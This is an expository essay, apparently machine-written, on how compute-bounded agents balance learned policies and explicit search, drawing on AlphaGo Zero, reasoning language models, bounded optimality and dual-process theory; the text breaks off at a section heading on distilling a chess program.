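# The Balance Between Learned Intuition and Explicit Search in Compute-Bounded Agents

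## Learned policies, explicit search and systems that use both

A compute-bounded agent is a person or machine that makes decisions with limited time, memory and energy for computation. It can respond immediately using what it learned in training, as a strong chess player does in a familiar position, or it can work through alternatives until time runs out. Psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have all studied this division, mostly under different names, and today's strongest AI systems do both. It is still unknown whether limited computation forces every agent to divide its effort this way, or whether only the agents that exist so far do so. The answer affects what to expect from an AI system that improves itself, since such a system might change the division or abandon it.

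Game-playing programs are the clearest examples. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces their standard design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, a search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function gives each resulting position a numerical score. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had the same basic design but used neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers that are set during training) to score positions and suggest which moves to examine.

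### The two methods

Explicit search means generating and comparing alternatives for the case at hand. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for a possible action or answer, and $Q(s,a)$ for how good that answer is in that situation. Search computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a),$$

the answer with the highest $Q$, and it starts computing only when $s$ arises. The cost grows with how far one looks, often steeply. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead means 900 sequences and looking four ahead means 810,000. Any real search therefore stops early or skips branches, and what it returns is an approximation to $a^*(s)$.

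A learned policy is a trained function $f$ that maps a situation straight to an answer. Usually $f$ is a neural network, and computing $f(s)$ takes one forward pass: one run of the network from input to output, with a fixed number of steps however hard the case. Training picks the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise an average loss over a distribution $D$ of cases,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(s),\, a^*(s)\big)\big],$$

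where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output lies from a good answer.

This is amortization: paying a large cost once, in training, so that each later answer is cheap. The word came into machine learning from statistical inference, according to Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, though researchers in robot control had been doing the same thing without the name. A control policy takes in the angles and velocities of a robot's joints and puts out the torques, and so replaces an optimization problem that the robot would otherwise have to solve afresh at every instant. The savings can be enormous. In one of Amos's examples a trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Those two figures make the network 20,000 times faster. (Amos gives 25,000, presumably from unrounded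 times.)

The loss above requires good answers to copy, which often means running the search on every training case. It also works poorly when a case has several equally good answers. For example, a car can pass a tree on the left or on the right, but a network that minimises squared distance to a mixture of both answers will steer towards their average and hit the tree. The alternative is to train on $Q$ directly, without worked answers, by adjusting $\theta$ so that the policy's own outputs score well. Amos notes that this training usually needs the gradient of $Q$ (how the score changes as the answer changes) and can settle on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

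Search and learned networks differ most in whether their results carry over from one state to another. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a search can find a strong action from one state but does not generalise to other states, as a network does. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay on AI safety, Beren Millidge calls the two methods direct and amortized optimization and asks what each would become with unlimited computation. Direct optimization would find the best solution to the problem. Amortized optimization would find the best possible inference about the solution from its training data, so if the data contain nothing that points to the true solution, further fitting will not find it. Millidge argues that this matters for safety because a planner with enough compute can act in ways that bear no resemblance to its past behaviour, while an amortized agent's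 behaviour in a new situation depends on how well its network generalises.

### The amortization gap and the break-even point

A policy that answers in one pass will sometimes answer worse than a full search would have. The amortization gap is the average size of that shortfall:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\,Q(s,a^*(s)) - Q(s,f(s))\,\big].$$

The gap can never be negative, because $a^*(s)$ is by definition the best answer. But it is an average, so a policy that is perfect in 99 cases out of 100 and disastrous in the last can still have a small gap. A gap measured on familiar cases is also weak evidence of how the policy will do on unfamiliar ones.

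The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder is a model that explains each data point $x$, say an image, by a few hidden variables $z$. For every image one wants a distribution $q(z|x)$ as close as possible to the true distribution $p(z|x)$ of the hidden variables given that image. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when the two distributions agree, so the best choice within the permitted family is the one that minimises it:

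$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

One can find $q^*$ by optimizing separately for each image, or train a network to output some $q$ in a single pass. The amortization gap is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p)$.

Cremer and colleagues measured this gap, the error from answering in one pass, on three sets of images. With the simplest family of distributions, the gap made up 1.34 of a total error of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits, 4.22 of 7.28 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on small colour photographs. So on the hardest data, the gap accounted for most of the error, and the limited family of distributions accounted for much less. A larger network narrowed the gap on the clothing pictures to 3.09.

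In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to simulated robots, comparing a policy network's output with the best policy of the same mathematical form. In the states they examined, the network's choice was far from the best one. This did little harm to performance when they tested the trained robot, but during training it kept the robot from trying the most valuable actions and so from collecting the most useful data. To address this, they used a network that revises its answer over several steps, using feedback on the score of each attempt, which moves it slightly from a pure policy towards search.

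When is training worth its price? Let $T$ be the cost of training, $c$ the cost of one fast answer and $C$ the cost of one search. After $N$ cases the trained agent has spent $T + cN$ and the searching agent $CN$. The totals meet at

$$N = \frac{T}{C-c}.$$

Suppose training a policy takes $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ units of compute, each use of the policy takes $c = 1$, and each search takes $C = 1{,}001$. Training then saves compute overall only if the policy is used more than 1,000 times. An agent that will meet only 100 such cases should search each time, which takes 100,100 units in total, compared with 1,000,100 for training and using the policy. At 10,000 cases, the policy takes about a tenth as much compute as search, including training.

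The formula assumes that the policy and the search give equally good answers. If the policy's answers are worse by the equivalent of 500 units of computation per case, the saving per use drops from 1,000 to 500 and the break-even point doubles to 2,000 uses. If they are worse by 1,000 units or more, training never breaks even. When the policy learns by copying a search, producing $M$ worked examples takes $CM$ units of computation before any learning begins, so if $c$ is tiny the policy needs at least roughly $M$ further uses to break even. Amortization therefore suits problems that recur many times in similar form.

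### Names from psychology and from reinforcement learning

Many papers use the vocabulary of dual-process theory, an account of human reasoning that psychologists still dispute. The theory distinguishes System 1, or intuition, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, from System 2, which is slow, conscious and rule-following. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) map a neural network that picks moves without lookahead to System 1 and a tree search to System 2. They also describe how a human player's good intuition picks out the lines worth analysing, and how repeated analysis improves that intuition.

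Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, distinguishes between model-free and model-based agents. A model-free agent learns from experience which actions or situations tend to lead to reward, and uses what it has learned to choose actions. A model-based agent can predict what each action would lead to, and typically uses the predictions to plan. Millidge treats model-free as close to amortized and model-based as close to direct, which is right as a rule of thumb. However, a model-based method can also produce an amortized policy. Amos shows one for a simulated humanoid, where the method used the model during training and the finished policy maps states directly to actions.

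The loop that Anthony and colleagues describe in human players also works in software. They tested it on a 9 × 9 board in Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges. They started with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and runs more of them for moves that have done well so far. They trained a network to imitate a search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without any lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then put the network inside the search to suggest promising moves. The combined program won 97% of its games against the plain search, even though consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

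### One round of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, ran this loop at a much larger scale, starting from random play and using no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the full procedure.

The system is built around a single network. Given a position $s$, the network returns a list of move probabilities $p$, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. It also returns a value $v$ that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The learned policy could play Go by itself by always picking the move with the highest probability in $p$.

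The program instead uses $p$ and $v$ to steer a tree search. Every move in the tree carries a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and the network's initial probability $P$. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest $Q + U$, where

$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

and $k$ is a constant. The bonus $U$ is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so evidence from the search gradually outweighs the network's first impression. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network once on it, adds it to the tree and passes its $v$ back up the path to update the averages. It does this 1,600 times per move, in about 0.4 seconds.

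The search outputs the number of times it visited each move, and the shares of visits are the search probabilities $\pi$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the search visited them 1,200, 300 and 100 times in 1,600 simulations. The search probabilities are then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, so the most probable move is now the first instead of the second. The program plays a move according to $\pi$, continues to the end of the game and records the winner as $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

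Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi\cdot\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$; in the invented example it falls from 1.13 to 0.70 if the network learns to copy the search exactly. The last term limits overfitting by discouraging very large parameters. Here $c$ is a small constant, no longer the cost of an answer. Each round produces 25,000 self-play games, and the network trains on positions from the most recent 500,000 games. A new version of the network takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best.

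Search produces the targets that the network is trained to predict, and the trained network makes the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher, and this repeated cycle has since served as a small-scale model of self-improvement.

Search clearly still made an overwhelming difference at the end of training. After 40 days, Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, at 5,185. Elo is a scale of relative playing strength on which only differences carry meaning. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their games, so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. By this formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That exact figure is unreliable because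 the ratings come from a tournament among a handful of programs, and a gap of 2,130 points is far outside the range where anyone can check the formula.

AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, had a rating of 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors. The later network was rated 3,055 when it chose each move in a single pass. After two years of better methods and more training, a policy alone nearly matched an earlier program that used search, and the new policy combined with search was stronger still. The 3,055 rating does not measure learning without search, because search produced every target from which the network learned its moves.

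### Written steps as a kind of search

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes a forward pass. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. *HyperThink* (2026) describes the difference in terms of sampling. For a query $q$, a model that answers directly samples its response as $r \sim p(\cdot\,|\,q)$. A model in thinking mode first samples a trace of intermediate work, $c \sim p(\cdot\,|\,q)$, and then a response that depends on both the trace and the query, $r \sim p(\cdot\,|\,c, q)$. Both modes can use the same network $p$, in which case they differ only in the number of passes made before the response. Thinking is therefore a form of test-time compute, meaning computation spent on a particular case when it arises.

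Every frontier model now reasons, according to *Exstill* (2026), and many let the user set how long. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about two and a half times as many output tokens. The cleanest comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) does this on a task of sorting astronomical observations into five classes, and reports gains of 7 to 12 percentage points with thinking on for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model tested. Even this comparison is not always clean, because the lowest setting of one Gemini model still allows a little reasoning, according to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026).

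A reasoning model's written work does some of what a tree search does. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behaviour can arise. The company DeepSeek trained a base language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems, rewarding correct final answers and a required layout, without instructing it how to reason. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its work, abandon failing approaches and try others. The finished model, R1, also adjusts its effort to the problem, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition mathematics problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of problems on a single attempt, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same base. Not all of that difference is due to longer thinking, because the two models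 also had different training after the base stage.

The clearest difference between a reasoning model and AlphaGo Zero is that the reasoning model keeps no explicit search tree. Tree-of-Thoughts builds such a tree around a language model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model proposes several next steps from each partial solution and rates each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and an ordinary search algorithm expands the promising branches and drops the rest. Asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a system can try 13 − 9 = 4, judge that the remaining 4, 4 and 10 look workable, and find (10 − 4) × 4. A reasoning model instead writes a single sequence. It may mention several options, but *TSLM* (2026) points out that it cannot keep them as separate parallel branches.

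Failed attempts also stay in the text and influence what the model writes next, whereas a tree search would delete them. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when this method can still succeed. Ruling out an early wrong step eliminates every attempt that could follow from it, which is far more useful than ruling out a single complete attempt. They prove that if a model can identify the earliest mistake in its failed attempts with reasonable reliability, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, even where independent attempts would need to be exponentially many. If it notices only late mistakes, rereading its failures gives no such advantage over independent attempts.

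AlphaGo Zero and reasoning models also differ in where the search procedure comes from. DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's rules for selecting, expanding and averaging, and training supplied only $p$ and $v$. In a reasoning model, training supplies the procedure too. A learned policy makes each decision to go on, double back or stop, so the same network is the fast method when it answers at once and the slow one when it writes out a long chain of reasoning. The steps need not be in words. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons entirely in its internal numerical states, and found that it moved towards one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases.

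### Four views of the division

Researchers interpret this record in four ways. Some hold that every compute-bounded agent must use both methods, because no policy within its compute limit is good enough in every case and no search within that limit gets far without learned guidance. Others expect training to absorb search, so that a large enough network will eventually produce in one pass the answers that now require long search. A third group argues that some problems will always need search, because no amount of training can make them solvable in a fixed number of steps. A fourth group thinks the distinction is not fundamental, because policy and search are only two familiar ways of using computation among many, and better-designed agents may use methods that fit neither name.

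## The case that every compute-bounded agent must balance the two

An agent with limited memory cannot store a good answer for every situation it might meet, so it has to work some answers out. It also has too little time to work out every answer, and many situations recur, so it does better to store some. If this reasoning holds for any agent with limited computation, the best design always combines a learned policy with explicit search, and only the proportions vary between agents. Testing this claim requires a definition of "best" that accounts for the computation used in thinking.

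### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes such a definition, called bounded optimality. It rejects older standards of rationality as either impossible to meet or not worth meeting. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no physical agent can do because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program meets this second standard if it always finds the right move, even if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

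The agent can't easily fix this by optimising its choice of computations too, because finding the best sequence itself takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that this is often a harder problem than the one the agent started with. The same difficulty applies to I. J. Good's 1971 suggestion that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses.

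Their way out is to compare whole programs instead of single actions or single trains of thought. A machine $M$ can run some finite set of programs $L_M$. Write $V(l, M, E)$ for how well things go on average when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

No separate penalty for computation time is needed here, because a program that computes for too long acts too late and gets a lower $V$. Since $L_M$ is finite, at least one program is always the best, so some program can always meet the standard. A chess programmer who works to this standard would choose whatever division between stored openings and lookahead wins the most games on the given computer and time limit. The best division might be different with a faster computer or a longer time limit.

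Resource-rational analysis applies the same idea to people. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, defines human rationality as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, and takes the mathematics from bounded optimality. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises the approach as treating bounded rationality as "optimality under constraints". *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) writes the problem as choosing the computation $c$ that gives the largest value of

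$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $u(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ and $p_c(x|a)$ is the agent's estimate, after doing computation $c$, of how likely action $a$ is to lead to $x$. Suppose a quick guess finds an option worth 10 on average at no cost, and a minute of thought finds one worth 13. The minute is worth spending only if it costs less than 3. A shortcut that often goes wrong can therefore be the right method to use. (No agent can evaluate this expression for free, so real agents need cheap estimates of what further thought is worth.)

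Neither definition requires the best program to contain both a learned policy and a search. Russell and Subramanian left this open on purpose. They care first about what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all", and they wanted to leave room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system can act well without planning. They also agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. So the need for a balance has to come from facts about the environment and the resources that learning and searching use, since it doesn't follow from bounded optimality alone.

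### When an answer is worth storing

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what kind of facts would require an agent to balance learned intuition and explicit search. The model treats learning as filling in a table of answers.

An agent faces $n$ cases, each belonging to some problem type, and type $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of them. Learning the answer to one type costs $t$. After that, each case of that type costs $c$, where a search would have cost $C$. The agent will meet type $i$ about $n p_i$ times and save $C - c$ each time, so learning pays when $n p_i (C-c) > t$, or

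$$p_i > \frac{t}{n(C-c)}.$$

This is the earlier break-even formula applied to one type at a time. With $t = 10{,}000$ and $C - c = 100$, a type has to come up more than 100 times to be worth learning. If $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, it must account for more than one case in 10,000.

Now suppose there are a million types and their frequency falls as 1/rank, so the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The reciprocals of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 add up to about 14.39, so the most common type accounts for 1/14.39, or 6.9%, of all cases. The type at rank $i$ accounts for $1/(14.39\,i)$, which stays above one in 10,000 up to rank 694. The agent should learn those 694 types, which cover about 49% of the cases it will meet, and use search for the rest.

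If $c = 1$ and $C = 101$, this mixed agent spends about 58 million units in all. An agent that always searched would spend 101 million, and one that learned every type in advance would spend about 10 billion. The best mixture shifts as the agent gets more use:

| Number of cases | Types worth learning | Share of cases they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 694 | 49% |
| 10 million | 6,947 | 65% |
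| 100 million | about 69,500 | 81% |
| 1 billion | about 695,000 | 97% |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in use adds roughly 16 percentage points to the share of cases handled by learning, because the types that newly become worth learning are ten times as numerous but each is much rarer. This slow growth is the best argument that every compute-bounded agent must balance learning and search, since even a hundred times more use leaves almost a fifth of cases to search.

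In the table, a mixture of learning and search is best only between about 1,440 and 1.44 billion cases. Below that range the agent should learn nothing, and above it the agent should learn everything and never search. Limited memory would extend the range upwards, because an agent with room for only 100,000 types could cover at most 84% of cases from storage, however long it ran. A world that kept producing new types would extend it too. But then the need for search comes from the memory limit or the novelty, and one has to show that a given agent faces one or the other.

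The model also omits generalisation. A learned function can give good answers to inputs it was never trained on. In Go, nearly every position after the opening is new, so a table of positions would be almost useless, yet AlphaGo Zero's network played strongly with no lookahead. Suppose that learning one type also gives the agent good answers to nine others of similar frequency. The training compute per type then falls to a tenth, which has the same effect as ten times more use and raises coverage from 49% to 65%. If learning carried over to every type, the agent would train once and never search again. So the case for a balance depends heavily on how far learning carries over to unfamiliar cases.

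### What AlphaZero agents learn best

The assumption that frequency falls as 1/rank has some empirical support. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found nearly the same pattern in games played by AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the AlphaGo Zero method to other board games. They trained agents of many sizes and ranked board positions by how often the agents reached them. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency fell as $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a language. Random moves gave a similar curve, so it comes mostly from the structure of the game. Every game starts from the same position and branches out, so early positions recur far more often than late ones.

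Neumann and Gros measured the error in the agents' networks' predictions of who would win at Connect Four, and found that it rose steadily from common positions to rare ones. The trend was much the same when they compared the predictions with the true results under perfect play, which they calculated with a conventional search program. The common positions took that program by far the longest to solve, because more of the game remained to be played. Solving time fell exponentially with a position's frequency rank, counting from the most common.

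So the networks did best where search takes the most compute. In the terms of the illustration, common positions have both a high $p$ and a high $C$, and both make an answer worth learning. This fits Michaud and colleagues' theory of language models, in which a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and a larger network has room for more of them. The fit is loose, because the theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills, much like the threshold in the illustration, while Neumann and Gros found a smooth slope. They think this is probably because board positions are not independent, so the networks can generalise from one position to others.

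The curves show on which positions a trained network is most accurate. They don't show the order in which it learned them. However, an earlier abstract, *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero*, describes the agents as learning to model early positions first.

Favoring common positions in learning sometimes made the agents worse, which complicates an argument about optimal design. In Oware and checkers, games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common even though little depends on them. Playing strength in these games rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros found that the larger networks predicted these late positions better and the important early ones worse. An agent that allocated its learning well would weight each type of position by how much depends on it as well as by how often it arises. Neumann and Gros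 also cite a chess experiment in which networks solved puzzles better when trained on evenly sampled positions than when trained on positions in proportion to how often people reach them.

AlphaZero's training thus tends to favour frequent cases, roughly in line with the threshold rule, but no part of the procedure calculates which cases are worth the effort. The experiment also can't show that a balance is necessary, since every agent in it searched with 300 simulations per move.

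### How many systems an agent should have

Even if an agent should spend more effort on some cases than on others, it doesn't follow that it should have exactly two ways of responding. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind would have two systems rather than one, or 93.

In their model, an agent has a set of cognitive systems that each spend a different amount of computation on a problem. The agent selects one system for each problem, and that system produces the decision. Having more systems lets the agent match its effort more closely to the problem, but also increases the time and effort needed to choose among them.

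Suppose an agent averages 60 points per decision with one system, 80 with two well-chosen systems, 86 with three and 88 with four. If having to choose between systems takes away 10 points for each system beyond the first, the net scores are 60, 70, 66 and 58, and two systems are best. If it takes away only 4 points per extra system, the scores are 60, 76, 78 and 76, and three are best. If it takes away 25, one is best. The best number also depends on the environment. When problems are all much alike, one system might already average 85 points and a second might add only 3, too little to make up for losing even 4.

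In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), an earlier version of their 2021 paper, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths calculated the best set of systems for two kinds of environment: a single choice between two options, and planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which each action affects, partly by chance, what the agent faces next. The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and on the resources needed to choose between systems. When two were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. The 2021 paper adds that under "a plausible range of conditions" the best fast system does not deliberate at all.

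This holds even if the agent doesn't reason about which system to use. Milli and colleagues argue that the analysis covers any selection mechanism that becomes harder to use as systems are added, including simple habit. An agent that learns by trial and error which system to use will take longer to learn if it has more of them to try, and its mistakes hurt its performance in the meantime.

This is the most direct theoretical support for a dual design, but it is conditional, since in some environments the best number of systems is one. The slow system differs from the fast one in how long it works, and only a system that does no deliberation resembles a learned policy in the sense used here. A model of this kind might even favour many levels of effort for today's reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, adjusts the length of its reasoning as it goes. If selecting an additional level of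 effort takes almost no extra computation, there is little reason to limit such a model to two levels.

### Two policies from one objective

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, reach a dual design by another route. They start from the problem of generalisation. A learner that fits its past experience too closely will fit the accidents in it as well, and one standard remedy is to prefer whatever gives the shortest total description of the data:

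$$L(M) + L(D|M).$$

Here $M$ is a model and $D$ is the data. $L(M)$ is the length of the model's description, and $L(D|M)$ is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from the model. A more complicated model has a longer description but needs fewer corrections.

Moskovitz and colleagues treat an agent's own behaviour as the data. Their agent has a control policy $\pi$, which decides what it does, and a default policy $\pi_0$, which serves as a compressed summary of what it usually does. Training maximises

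$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi|\pi_0)\big],$$

where $R$ is reward and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. The agent therefore tries to earn reward while keeping the default simple and departing from it as little as possible. Both policies are recurrent neural networks (networks that carry some memory from one step to the next) with the same structure and the same inputs. The only built-in difference is that training adds noise to the default network in a way that penalises complexity.

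In one simulation, the agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and one goal came up more often than the other. The complete agent reached both goals. When the control network was removed, the agent went only to the more frequent goal, whatever the cue. The default network had received the cue throughout training but had learned to ignore it. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this with patients with prefrontal cortex damage, who often head for a familiar place when asked to go somewhere new.

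A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why ignoring the cue can be the better choice. Suppose that at a fork, left leads to the common goal and right to the rare one. If the default goes left with probability 0.9, each left turn takes $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$ nats to describe, and each right turn takes $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. If the rare goal comes up one time in ten, the average is 0.33 nats. If the goals are equally common, a default that ignores the cue can do no better than even odds, and every turn takes 0.69 nats. Suppose also that reading the cue would reduce these figures to zero but make the default more complex by the equivalent of 0.5 nats per decision. The default should then ignore the cue in the first case and read it in the second. As in the storage model, what the process that uses less compute should handle depends on how often each situation comes up.

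The 2023 preprint *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* varied the weight on the default's complexity. With a low weight, the default grew complicated and nearly always chose correctly by itself. With a high weight, it became close to random, and the control network had to override it constantly. Total description length was lowest in between, at a weight of exactly 1. This is a useful check on the method but weak evidence for the theory, because training with a weight of 1 minimises that total.

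The result falls short of the universal claim in two ways. First, the objective contains two policies from the outset, so the simulations can explain how work comes to be divided between two processes, but not why there are two. (The preprint notes that further levels could be added, but the team had not tried this.) Second, and more important here, both networks are learned policies, and neither generates alternatives and compares them. In another simulation, the control network produced the pattern of choices that psychologists usually read as a sign of planning, without running any search at the moment of decision. Under other settings, the agent's behaviour fell somewhere between planning and habit, as people's often does. Limited resources can therefore produce a division of labour in which neither process uses explicit search.

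### Whether minds show an optimum or a history

Much of the appeal of these models is that people appear to have both habits and deliberation. But human minds may have this structure because of how they evolved. Evolution modifies existing brains and can't redesign them from scratch, so the habit system could be an old mechanism that survived when a newer one developed beside it. An engineer with the same number of neurons and the same energy might build something else. Some human responses also seem inefficient. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so an efficient guesser would lean towards judging the larger one heavier.

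Defenders of resource-rational analysis reply that the method works out the best use of limited resources and then measures how close people come to it, without assuming that minds are optimal. Lieder did this for choices among several risky options. He automatically derived the best heuristics for the task, compared people's decisions with them, and concluded that the decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. He also found that people gradually get better at choosing strategies with practice, which is one way a mind could move towards the optimum from any starting point.

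I think — no theorist can rest on that reply alone, because the costs in such a model are partly the theorist's choice.

If we can explain every departure from the optimum by adding another computational demand, any behaviour will count as optimal. The reply works only where someone has measured those demands independently. A good score on one gambling task is also little evidence that the mind's whole design is close to the best available.

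The objection weakens the human evidence for the universal claim but not the theoretical argument, which concerns the best program rather than the one evolution produced. Evidence from machines only partly avoids the objection, because machines are also shaped by their histories. Programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search rules, and although DeepSeek-R1 learned its own way of reasoning, its base model had already learned from human writing, which includes many examples of people working through problems.

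There is a related difficulty in reading two systems off behaviour. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model the probability of choosing option $x$ from a menu $S$ as

$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is best in } S].$$

With probability $\alpha$, deliberation overrides intuition and the agent finds the best option. Otherwise the agent chooses intuitively, at random but favouring options with a high attractiveness $w$. The model fitted one dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models. Yet Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes a person who remembers the best option with probability $\alpha$, without deliberating, and otherwise chooses loosely. They also derive the formula from a constrained optimization problem. A good fit to people's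 choices therefore can't establish that a fast stored process and a slow search produced them.

### From "best under these conditions" to "every agent must"

The claim that every compute-bounded agent must balance learned intuition and explicit search is false if taken literally. Only 5,478 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so a program can store the right move for each and never search. An agent built to solve a single unusual problem has no reason to train a policy first. A controller that must respond faster than any search can finish has to rely on what it has stored. The best program for each of these three compute-bounded agents uses only one method.

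These cases don't rule out a narrower claim. If an agent meets more kinds of situation than it has the resources to learn, if some of them recur often enough to be worth learning, and if it has time to search when it meets an unfamiliar one, then a program that combines learning and search will beat a program restricted to either. People and current general-purpose AI systems meet these conditions. The storage model and the work of Milli and colleagues both support a claim of this kind, which depends heavily on its conditions.

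Even then, "must" can overstate the penalty for using only one method. In the illustration with a million cases, the agent that only searched used about 1.7 times as much computation as the mixed agent, and somewhat faster hardware would make up the difference. The agent that learned everything in advance used about 170 times as much. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which an agent may need a machine that is faster by a constant factor. A design that only searched could meet that standard if its disadvantage stayed within a fixed factor as problems became harder. AlphaGo Zero, however, was far weaker without search.

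How much performance an agent loses without each method is therefore an empirical question, and the amount of search that can replace a given amount of training differs from task to task. The condition most open to doubt is that agents will keep meeting more situations than they have the compute to learn. This depends on how much compute it takes to learn each situation, which falls whenever a network generalises better.

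## The case that training can absorb search

Some researchers expect networks to generalise so well that a single pass reproduces what a search finds. Search would then be useful mainly for producing training data. The Hex network of Anthony and colleagues gave this view early support by slightly outplaying the search it was trained to imitate.

The view has a modest version and an ambitious one. Write $f$ for a network and $S(f)$ for the choices a search makes when $f$ guides it. The modest version holds that for any given search, some later network can match it in one pass. The ambitious version holds that repeated training eventually reaches a network for which

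$$S(f) = f$$

in practically every position. Searching would then only return the network's own answer, and the agent could stop doing it. Noughts and crosses has such a network, because the game is small enough to store in full. Chess has far too many positions for that, but strong search programs can supply as many worked answers as a researcher can pay for, which makes it a good place to test the view.

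### Distilling a chess program into a network

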